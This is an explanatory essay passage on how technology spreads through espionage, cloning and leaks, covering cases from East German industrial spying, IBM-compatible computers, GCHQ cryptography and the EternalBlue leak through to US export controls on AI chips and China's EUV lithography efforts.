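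That is what they found. The spies may have been sent to industries that were going to do well anyway, so the researchers tried two other methods. One used only information from informants who were already in place at the beginning of the period, and the other looked at what happened when an informant suddenly stopped reporting. Both showed somewhat larger effects. The stolen information also didn't predict how West Germany was doing compared with other rich countries.

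The published paper estimates that without espionage East German productivity, as a share of West Germany's, would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. An industry half as productive as its Western counterpart would thus have been about 43% as productive. In the draft, the average gap was 189% and would have been 6.3 percentage points wider without espionage, which lowers the same ratio by only 2–3%. Both versions find that spying helped, but the size of the estimate depends heavily on the method. The draft also found a much larger effect in electronics, where the gap would have been 562% instead of 416%.

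A relatively small number of high-quality reports produced most of the benefit, so a holder could stop thousands of leaks and still lose a great deal through one good one. Industries already close to the Western level gained the most, as we would expect if a copier needs skill to use what it steals.

Glitz and Meyersson found that spying also crowded out East Germany's own research, which they measured with patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis had argued that the whole programme failed because the secrecy needed for stealing harmed science, which depends on openness. Glitz and Meyersson think it was a success overall. But their main estimate holds domestic research constant, so if spying reduced that research, the net benefit was probably smaller than that estimate. East Germany was still far behind at the end, even after decades of stealing from West Germany, a neighbour that shared its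 language.

### Amdahl, Hitachi and the mainframe

IBM's commercial rivals had an easier time. Gene Amdahl, the chief architect of System/360, left IBM in 1970 to start a company, which delivered its first computer to a NASA institute in New York in June 1975. The machine ran IBM's own operating systems and did more work for the money than IBM's best model. Amdahl didn't need to take a 360 apart to learn how it worked, and he had good American chips and the Japanese company Fujitsu as an investor and partner.

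IBM couldn't simply refuse to let rival computer makers' customers use its software. The US government had been suing it as a monopolist since 1969. In 1984, to end a similar case in Europe, IBM promised that within four months of announcing a new mainframe, it would tell competitors how the machine connected to other products. It could still hinder copiers by cutting prices or moving parts of the operating system into microcode. The CIA noticed this and predicted that Soviet spies would start targeting IBM itself.

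Hitachi had the same problem and tried to solve it by theft. In 1981 it obtained some of the confidential workbooks for IBM's newest mainframe and asked an American consultant to find the rest. The consultant, a former IBM employee, told IBM. The FBI was already running a fake consulting firm in Silicon Valley, and employees of Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric paid it about $650,000 for IBM secrets before the arrests in June 1982. Hitachi pleaded guilty and was fined $10,000, but its settlement with IBM cost far more.

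Hitachi was a capable company and could have bought and studied the new computer once IBM started delivering it, so it was mainly paying to learn about it sooner. A company that copies mainframes earns most of its money before IBM brings out the next model, and starting a year earlier could double the time it has to sell.

Amdahl and Hitachi took a fair share of the market but never replaced IBM. Whenever IBM changed its design, they had to change theirs to match. Both stopped making IBM-compatible mainframes around 2000 rather than pay to match another change.

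### Copying the PC in a clean room

IBM announced its Personal Computer in August 1981. A small team in Florida had used parts that other companies already sold, to get it out within about a year. The processor came from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and both companies remained free to sell them to others. IBM also published a manual with the circuit diagrams, because it wanted other companies to make add-on cards.

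The only important part that belonged to IBM was the BIOS (basic input/output system), a short program stored in a permanent memory chip. It starts the computer, and other programs use it to read the keyboard or write to the screen. A competitor had to match its behaviour exactly or popular programs would crash.

IBM had also printed the entire BIOS in the manual, so anyone could read it. But copyright made it illegal to copy, and a programmer who had read it could hardly prove that his own version was original. In 1984 IBM accused two small manufacturers, Corona and Eagle, of copying the code, and both agreed to stop.

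Copyright covers the way a program is written but not what it does, so a company can legally write a different program that does the same job. The safest way is a clean room, which works like this:

1. One team studies IBM's code and tests how the real machine behaves.
2. It writes a specification of what each routine does. For example, when a program asks for the next key, the routine must return the key's code in a certain place. The specification contains none of IBM's code.
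3. Lawyers check that nothing of IBM's has slipped in.
4. A second team, whose members have never seen IBM's BIOS, writes a new program from the specification alone.
5. Testers run ordinary software on the result. If something fails, the first team can correct the specification, but it can't show the programmers how IBM solved the problem.

Everyone involved in the copying kept written records in case IBM sued. Phoenix Technologies, a software company in Massachusetts, even used a programmer who had worked on Texas Instruments processors and had no experience with Intel's.

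In a clean room, a company uses written messages to pass on everything useful except the part that the law protects. The Nth Country Experiment also relied on written messages, but to keep outside help from reaching its participants. IBM and Fujitsu later settled their dispute over mainframe software with an arrangement similar to a clean room. Fujitsu paid to study IBM's programs in a secure building and could take out only what it needed for compatibility.

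Compaq, founded by three former Texas Instruments managers, announced a portable PC with a clean-room BIOS in November 1982. It began shipping the machine the following March, 19 months after IBM announced its own PC, and sold $111 million worth of computers in its first year. Phoenix began licensing its BIOS to other manufacturers in 1984. After that, a company could make a PC without copying anything itself, by buying a processor from Intel, an operating system from Microsoft and a BIOS from Phoenix.

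### IBM tries to close the design

In September 1986 Compaq, which had copied IBM's PC, released a PC with Intel's new 386 processor about seven months before IBM announced one.

IBM responded in April 1987 with a new line, the PS/2. The important change was a new design for the add-on card slots, called Micro Channel, which was faster and easier to set up. IBM had patents on it. Competitors could license it for a royalty of up to 5% of their sales, and IBM also wanted money for the older PCs those companies had already sold.

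But cards for the old slots didn't fit the new ones. Customers had bought millions of the old cards, and few needed the extra speed. The competitors could keep selling PCs with the old slots, and these PCs ran the same programs on the same processors. In 1988 nine of the competitors, led by Compaq, announced their own improved slot, which still accepted the old cards. IBM eventually put the old slots back into some of its own models.

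IBM had protected System/360 by making it expensive for customers to leave. In 1987 IBM asked customers to leave a standard that their software and expansion cards already used and that other companies could supply, so the expense of switching now discouraged them from following IBM.

Estimates of IBM's market share depend on which computers are included. IBM sold most PCs of this type in the early 1980s, but it had less than a tenth of the world market by 1994, when Compaq overtook it as the largest manufacturer. It sold its PC business to Lenovo, a Chinese company, in 2005.

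### Why Compaq overtook IBM and the Soviets did not

The Soviet bloc copied the PC as well. Its main version, the ES-1840, appeared around 1986, about five years after the original. Compaq could order its processors from Intel, but the Soviets first had to copy the processor, and the CIA dates their version of the Intel chip family to 1983 at the earliest. They also needed disk drives, the technology in which they were furthest behind.

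Buying components also let a rival get ahead of IBM. Intel sold the 386 to everyone at the same time, so Compaq didn't have to wait for IBM to use it. A Soviet factory could only start copying a new chip after somebody had obtained one. Amdahl and Hitachi were in between. They had excellent components, but IBM still controlled the instruction set and operating system, and they never got ahead for long.

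CoCom's export controls caused part of the Soviet lag. If Soviet factories could have bought Intel's chips and American disk drives freely, they would have made much better computers. But the controls weren't the only obstacle. The Yerevan plant failed even with Japanese machinery it had obtained legally. The CIA lists other causes of the lag, including production quotas that rewarded quantity over quality, managers with no reason to take risks, and so much secrecy that Soviet institutes repeated each other's work. Officials also limited access to computers because they worried that people might use them against the state.

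Low production volume made these problems worse. Western and Japanese companies shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. American chip makers said they found the faults in their production lines by producing at high volume, because a fault that ruins one chip in a thousand shows up quickly when a factory makes a million. Even with a stolen design, the Soviets could learn to make a chip well only by making a lot of them.

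## Secret cryptography and stolen hacking tools

Software needs no production line, and intelligence agencies have lost control of both their cryptography and their hacking tools. Outsiders reinvented the cryptography and published it. Foreign spies copied the hacking tools, and at least one insider sold some.

### Encryption without a shared secret

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. An embassy could send one by courier, but strangers had no safe way to share one. Public-key encryption solves this problem. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps secret a second key that unlocks it.

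James Ellis worked at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. According to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*, a 1940s Bell Labs paper on hiding phone calls in noise gave him the idea in 1969 for encryption in which the sender needs no key. In the phone system, the receiver adds noise to the line and subtracts it from what he hears. Ellis wrote a secret paper in January 1970 proving that written messages could work the same way. But his scheme needed enormous tables, and Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* calls it thoroughly impractical.

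His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method, which he described in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973). The receiver picks two prime numbers and sends out only their product. Here is an example with tiny primes.

1. The receiver picks 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33.
2. The sender wants to send the number 2. She raises it to the 33rd power, which gives 8,589,934,592, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 8.
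3. The receiver subtracts 1 from each prime, which gives 2 and 10. The smallest number that both divide is 10. He now needs a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when he multiplies it by 33 and divides by 10. Seven works, because 7 × 33 = 231.
4. He raises 8 to the 7th power, which gives 2,097,152, and divides by 33. The remainder is 2, the original message.

(Cocks did the last two steps separately for each prime, which gives the same answer.) An eavesdropper sees 33 and 8, but she can't find the 7 without the two primes. Anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11, but if the primes have hundreds of digits each, nobody knows how to split their product in a reasonable time with an ordinary computer.

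A third GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, found a different method in 1974. In *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* he admitted that it was safe only as long as no one discovered a good way to solve the underlying problem, but thought the same would be true of any such method. It was also slow, because the two sides had to send three bits for every bit of the message.

### The same discoveries in public

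In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers at Stanford, published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. They also described public-key encryption in general terms, but had no good system for it. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found one in 1977, which became known as RSA. RSA is nearly the same as Cocks's system, except that Cocks always used the product as the power, while RSA lets the receiver choose a smaller one.

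| Discovery | At GCHQ | In public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | Over 6 years |
| A practical system using primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | About 3½ years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | Under 3 years |

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* says that Diffie and Hellman did not know of the British work. GCHQ said nothing about it until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died, and Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. So GCHQ seems to have kept its secret for 27 years but lost its lead in six or seven. With most other technologies, it is hard to separate what spies contributed from what the second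 team worked out alone. In this case, the whole gap is the time it took people who weren't trying to catch up with anyone to think of the same thing.

GCHQ also gained little from inventing the method first. The calculations were slow on the computers of the time, and an agency that could send keys by courier needed the method less than banks and shops would.

The NSA, the American counterpart of GCHQ, was unhappy that civilians were working on cryptography. In 1977 one of its employees wrote to a professional engineering society, warning that publishing such research might break export laws. MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper for some months while lawyers looked into it. By then *Scientific American* had already described the method.

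### The American export controls

American law treated encryption software as a munition, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. From 1992 the government quickly approved mass-market programs if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which a group of computers can try one by one. Each extra bit doubles that number, so no computer could try every 128-bit key. Netscape therefore made a strong version of its web browser, with 128-bit keys, for Americans and a weak 40-bit version for everybody else. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted by the weak version in eight days, using spare time on his colleagues' machines.

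Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had already given away much stronger encryption in 1991, when he released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon turned up abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years for exporting munitions, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into a working program.

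In 1993 the Clinton administration tried a compromise, a telephone chip called Clipper that the NSA had designed with fairly strong encryption. The government would keep a copy of every chip's key, split between two agencies, and could combine the halves when it had legal authority to listen in. Few people wanted to buy a phone on those terms, especially outside the United States. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could bypass the government's access and keep the encryption. The administration had largely given up on the chip by 1996. GCHQ wanted a similar system, and before the 1997 election it pressed the British government to outlaw public-key encryption unless the state held everyone's private keys, as Pessimists Archive describes.

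Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the State Department told him he would need an arms dealer's licence. In 1995 he challenged the controls in court. A federal judge ruled that source code was speech, which the US constitution protects, and in May 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The appeals court then withdrew its ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before that happened.

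Under the new rules of January 2000, companies could sell encryption with keys of any length to most of the world after a single government review. American software firms had lobbied for this change for years because their foreign competitors faced no such limits. Researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries by 1999.

### What the controls achieved

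The controls can't have done much to keep strong encryption from rival states, which had their own cryptographers and could read the same journals. But they did weaken the encryption that ordinary people used. Most people never change the settings a product comes with, so for most of the 1990s foreign customers of American software had encryption that a well-equipped agency could break. The export version of IBM's Lotus Notes, an office program, used 64-bit keys but gave 24 of the bits to the NSA, which left the agency only 40 to guess.

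If the controls were meant to keep eavesdropping easy for a few more years, they worked quite well. It is harder to say what would have happened if they had stayed in place. Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog (2024) quotes a talk's hypothetical scenario in which the world settles on a "janky, backdoored, government-standard cryptosystem" that outsiders could never properly examine. Bernstein complains that the talk doesn't answer obvious questions about its evidence.

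The weak encryption also outlasted the rules that had required it. Many websites kept accepting export-length keys so old browsers would still work. In 2015 researchers found a flaw, which they named FREAK, that let an attacker trick a modern browser and a website into using one of these keys. Breaking the key took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing. Roughly a third of encrypted websites were vulnerable, including the NSA's own, and Americans were as exposed as anyone else. A few months later another group found much the same problem in the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman had invented.

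### EternalBlue

A hacking tool usually depends on a mistake in somebody else's software. A mistake the manufacturer doesn't know about is called a zero-day, because the manufacturer has had no days to fix it. A program that takes advantage of the mistake is called an exploit. Once the manufacturer fixes the mistake, the exploit stops working on updated computers, so its owner can lose it without any theft. An agency that keeps a zero-day secret also leaves its own country's computers open to anyone else who finds it. The US government has a procedure for deciding when to tell the manufacturer, and disclosed 39 zero-days in 2023, according to the journalist Kim Zetter's site Zero Day.

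EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows, and the agency reportedly used it for about five years. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced an auction of tools from the Equation Group, the name security companies use for hackers they believe work for the NSA. Nobody has publicly established how the group got the tools. In January 2017 the Shadow Brokers published a list of file names, from which the NSA could tell roughly what they had. Microsoft cancelled its February updates and fixed the flaw on 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later, on 14 April.

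The March update protected people who had installed it, but many hadn't. On 12 May, four weeks after the leak, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread around the world, locking people's files and demanding money. It forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military intelligence used EternalBlue, along with other methods, in the NotPetya attack, which destroyed data in Ukraine and then at companies elsewhere. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from each attack in the billions of dollars.

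### Two tools that leaked earlier

The Shadow Brokers may not have been the first outsiders to get these tools. *Buckeye*, a 2019 report by the security company Symantec, describes a group of hackers who used a version of DoublePulsar, an Equation Group program for keeping control of a computer, on a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016. An hour later they attacked a school or university in Belgium. The Shadow Brokers released DoublePulsar more than a year later.

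Symantec had reason to think Buckeye got the tool from somewhere other than the leak. Buckeye's version worked on newer editions of Windows than the leaked one, and it had an extra layer of disguise that the tool's original developers may have added. Buckeye never used the program that the Equation Group used to manage its tools, so it probably had only a few of those tools. Symantec thinks Buckeye most likely recorded an Equation Group attack as it crossed a network and rebuilt the tools from the recording. It is less likely, in Symantec's view, that Buckeye took them from a badly secured server or got them from a disloyal insider.

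The report does not name China or the NSA. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak* says researchers have linked Buckeye to China's Ministry of State Security. CERT-EU (2019), which handles computer security for the EU's institutions, wrote more cautiously that the group "may have used" an Equation Group tool.

The evidence in a second case is stronger. In *The Story of Jian*, Itkin and Cohen (2021), of the security company Check Point, examined an exploit that Microsoft had attributed to a different Chinese group, APT31. They found that it closely matched EpMe, an Equation Group exploit dating from 2013 or earlier. Both contained the same arbitrary choices, such as a print job numbered 5 and a two-character name that makes no sense in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. These choices didn't affect how the exploit worked, so two programmers working separately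 were unlikely to have made the same ones.

That showed that somebody had copied, but not who, so Itkin and Cohen looked for signs that the copier had misunderstood the code. APT31's version had code for Windows 2000, which never had the mistake. The Equation Group's version had this code because it shared a component with another exploit that worked on Windows 2000. APT31's programmers had also left in a note calling the mistake an "overflow", which it wasn't, and had changed one numbering scheme only halfway, as if they were afraid of breaking something. They apparently didn't know which parts mattered, unlike Tupolev's engineers, who had copied the B-29's repair patch on purpose.

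A date inside the copy suggests APT31 had it by October 2014, so the Equation Group's lead could have been as short as a year or two. Programmers can fake such dates, though, and Itkin and Cohen could not observe the theft. They suggest that APT31 may have caught the exploit during an Equation Group attack on a Chinese target or on another network APT31 was watching, or taken it from the Equation Group's own servers. They can't rule out that both groups got it from someone else, but they found no trace of such a source.

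The copy worked until March 2017, when Microsoft fixed the mistake. Microsoft had learned of it from the American defence company Lockheed Martin, which suggests that APT31 was using the exploit against an American target. The fix also disabled the original, which shows that an owner can lose an exploit if a rival uses a stolen copy carelessly.

The two cases illustrate a problem for any agency with good hacking tools. It can't use most of them without sending at least part of them into an opponent's network. The Soviets had to wait for damaged B-29s to land near Vladivostok, whereas an agency deliberately puts its exploits on the enemy's computers.

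### Peter Williams

Agencies also have to worry about insiders, although neither of these cases required one. Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris, makes exploits for the intelligence agencies of the United States and its closest allies. Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, became Trenchant's general manager. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole eight exploits or parts of exploits and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that openly advertises the Russian government as a customer.

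According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams signed written contracts that paid him for each tool and then for continuing support. The contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, though he reportedly received only about $1.3 million. Zero Day reports that he earned more than $2.25 million from his job over the same period. Fuchs and Hall had not spied for money, but prosecutors said Williams wanted a bigger house and more jewellery. His lawyer said he was depressed and short of money.

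In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of the company's tools. Trenchant opened an investigation and had Williams oversee it. He let a subordinate take the blame and lose his job, and he kept selling tools even while he was meeting FBI agents about the case.

Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. Prosecutors wanted him to pay $35 million in compensation, based partly on his own statement to the FBI that two of the eight tools were worth about that much. The court eventually set the compensation at $11.3 million. His lawyer had argued that the tools were commercial products rather than classified ones, that he had picked those he thought would do the least harm, and that nobody had shown he knew they would go to the Russian government.

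The sentence did not recover the tools. Operation Zero had already sold them to at least one unauthorised user, according to the US Treasury, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*.

Another leak may be connected. In early 2026 researchers described Coruna, a set of tools for breaking into older iPhones. Both foreign spies and criminals had obtained it. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) relays a claim by two anonymous former L3Harris employees that Trenchant had built at least part of it. Williams is an obvious suspect, but Pixel Envy's *TechCrunch* notes that how Coruna leaked remains unclear.

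### Do controls on software ever work?

A US export order on two AI models revived the comparison with encryption in June 2026. Critics argued that the 1990s had already shown that governments can't control software.

The history supports a narrower claim, that no one could expect export controls to keep an already published method from a foreign state. By the time the government was limiting key lengths, anyone could look up RSA in a library. Hacking tools are a closer comparison to a model whose weights a company keeps to itself, because they were also secret files held by a few. Their owners still lost them, in at least one case within a couple of years. That is bad news for anyone guarding an AI model, though for different reasons from the ones critics usually give.

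Supporters of controls reply that a large AI model needs hardware that a short program does not. In the 1990s protesters printed a working RSA program on T-shirts, and any home computer could run it. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight, so a thief would need at least six AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each to run one copy at a reasonable speed.

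This is a good reason to doubt that a stolen model would spread as EternalBlue did after it leaked, when anyone with a laptop could use it. It is a much weaker reason to think that a state couldn't use one. Six chips fit in one server, and a government that can steal the weights of a leading model can surely get a server. But running enough copies to replace thousands of engineers or hackers would take thousands of chips, and a ban on selling them to that government could make a real difference.

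The comparison with hacking tools also leaves out one reason an AI model is easier to protect and one reason its theft is harder to counter. A company can sell access to its model without releasing the weights, whereas a spy has to send at least part of an exploit to the target. But Microsoft could make EternalBlue useless on any computer that installed an update, and nobody can do that to a stolen model.

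## Advanced chips and the machines that make them

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, from China. Training a leading model takes even more of these chips than running a stolen one on a large scale.

### Who makes an AI chip

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train large AI models, but it owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips for other companies). TSMC prints the circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers and cuts each wafer into dies, the bare chips. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it working. Nearly all of this memory comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and an American one, Micron. A packaging plant then joins the dies to the memory.

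China has its own company at each stage. Huawei designs AI chips, SMIC makes them, and CXMT makes memory. All three are behind, partly because of lithography, the step in which a machine uses light to project the circuit pattern onto the wafer.

Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and both Dutch and Japanese companies sell them. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. SMIC can make fairly advanced chips with the DUV machines it bought from ASML if it prints the finest layers in several passes, but each extra pass takes time and ruins more chips.

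### How an EUV machine works

ASML's machines cost around $250 million each, and the most advanced are about the size of a school bus, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). They work roughly like this:

1. A nozzle shoots tiny droplets of molten tin through a near-vacuum, 50,000 of them a second.
2. A laser hits each droplet twice. The first pulse flattens it, and the second turns it into plasma at about 200,000 °C, which gives off EUV light.
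3. A curved mirror collects the light, and more mirrors direct it onto the mask, which carries the circuit pattern.
4. Another set of mirrors shrinks the pattern to a quarter of its size and focuses it on the wafer. The wafer moves underneath, and the machine has to keep track of its position to within about a nanometre.

The machine uses mirrors because glass absorbs EUV light. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of it, so after ten of them less than 3% is left (0.7^10). The light source therefore has to be very powerful, and every mirror has to be almost perfect. The German company Zeiss takes months to make the mirrors.

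As with turbine blades, a rival who took one of these machines apart could measure the mirrors, if his instruments were as accurate as Zeiss's, but he wouldn't learn how to polish them. He also wouldn't learn how to keep tin off the first mirror for months at a time, or how ASML's software corrects for parts that expand as they warm. ASML has more than 800 suppliers, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*, a Vietnamese news article, so the rival would have to learn many of their trades too.

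Even ASML needed nearly two decades to get from its first working prototype, in 2001, to commercial chips in 2019. Its customers rely on the company for spare parts and repairs, so a country that got hold of a machine might not be able to keep it running.

### China's prototype

China has never had the chance to take apart a new extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. The United States began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to block EUV sales to China, and ASML says it has never sold one there.

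In December 2025, however, Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The report relies mainly on two anonymous people who knew about the project. They said the machine produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The team couldn't get enough power from a machine the size of ASML's, so theirs is many times larger. The machine's biggest weakness is its optics, because China can't buy them from Zeiss.

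The laboratory used parts from old ASML machines, which are sold second-hand, and restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. Middlemen sometimes hid who the real buyer was. About 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble lithography parts, and get a bonus when they succeed. A camera films each desk.

Former ASML engineers mattered more than the parts, and the sources said the work would have been nearly impossible without them. China began a recruitment drive in 2019, with signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), and some recruits worked under false names. ASML can't do much about this because European privacy laws limit how far it can track former employees, and confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce abroad. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer it had accused of stealing trade secrets, but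 he filed for bankruptcy and still works in Beijing with government support.

| Stage | ASML | China |
|---|---|---|
| Working prototype | 2001 | Early 2025 (makes light, but no chips) |
| Light source of about 250 watts in commercial machines | 2018 | None announced |
| Chips | 2019, for sale | Official target 2028, for working chips from the prototype; insiders say 2030 |

ASML's lead in building a prototype was about 24 years. If China makes its first EUV chips in 2030, the lead in making chips will be about 11 years. That would be fast progress, but making a few working chips with a prototype would still not be mass production.

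In October 2026 a Chinese start-up called Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source that it says produces more than 15 watts, though it didn't switch it on at the show. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* points out that the company seems to measure the power at the plasma, before the mirrors absorb any of it, while ASML measures it further along. Even if the figures were comparable, a machine with a sixteenth of the power would expose wafers at about a sixteenth of the speed. The company expects to need another three to five years to commercialise the light source, which is only one part of the machine.

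Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thinks China may be publicising prototypes partly to persuade Washington that the controls are pointless. He said China had also announced a DUV machine with great fanfare some years earlier, but he had not heard of anyone using it in mass production.

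China has made more progress with DUV since July 2026, when it began producing its own immersion DUV machines, the most advanced type, for limited commercial use (Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). The plan is to deliver five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, according to 최's Korean article *중국 다음 굴기는 EUV...'中 맨해튼 프로젝트' 재조명*. Analysts at the bank JPMorgan, quoted in the same article, say that building a few such machines is very different from building ones that print thousands of wafers accurately and quickly without breaking down.

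### The American rules since 2022

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them |
| October 2023 | Extended the rules to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China |
| December 2024 | Added more equipment and high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | Told foundries to check who they were making chips for |
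| April 2025 | Stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip |
| July–August 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again, in return for 15% of the revenue |
| January 2026 | Began to consider sales of the H200, a much better chip |
| November 2026 | Restricted the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad |

The first rules applied only to chips that were fast and could also exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on two of its best chips and sold these versions in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* (2026). A year after issuing the first rules, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security closed this and other loopholes (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced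 Chips* (2023)).

The rules now measure a chip mainly by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An Nvidia H100 does nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of only about 2,400. But its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good at running models, though not at training them.

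The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the conditions the following month. Officials would consider each application on its merits instead of refusing by default. A seller could ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it had shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples first. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were too powerful to qualify.

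In September 2025 the government also extended some restrictions to the affiliates of blacklisted companies, but in November it suspended that change for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

### How the chips still reached China

Smuggling is the simplest way around export controls. In November 2025, American prosecutors charged four people over exports that included 400 older A100 chips. In December, they announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At about $30,000 each, that would be roughly 5,000 chips.

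These are only the cases that investigators found. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody outside the trade can count the chips, just as nobody could count the spinning machines smuggled out of Britain in mislabeled boxes.

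Huawei also got many dies from TSMC, though American rules had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for it since 2020. In October 2024 a Canadian company that takes chips apart found a TSMC die in one of Huawei's AI chips. The order appeared to have come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Huawei's next chip used two dies each, so that was enough for about a million chips, minus any that failed in packaging. No smuggler is known to have moved nearly that many, and Huawei got the dies through just one customer whose orders TSMC didn't check well enough.

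The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) responded to cases like this. A foundry must now presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless it has good evidence that the chip isn't. The November 2026 rule made that presumption harder to overcome for Chinese designers and some others.

The third route was legal for years. A Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them in Malaysia or Thailand and train its model over the internet. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides computing to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that American authorities also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip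 Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that they began investigating the company in 2024.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came closer to the leading American models than many people in Washington had expected. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, claimed that Moonshot had trained it on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand (Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*). He may be right, but at the time he was also accusing Chinese companies of stealing from American models, and the administration was looking for ways to retaliate. It matters which version is true, because smuggling would have broken the existing rules, but those rules may not have covered remote use.

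The House of Representatives had passed a bill on remote access in January (Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The administration acted on 16 November, as Trump set off for a meeting with Xi Jinping. Its new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the details:

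- Data centres that share work count as one, so a company can't get round the limit by splitting a job between several of them.
- Chips already installed count too. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.
- Exporters need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the user is an American company. In that case the seller has to file a monthly report on where the chips went.
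- Companies can still rent computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers.

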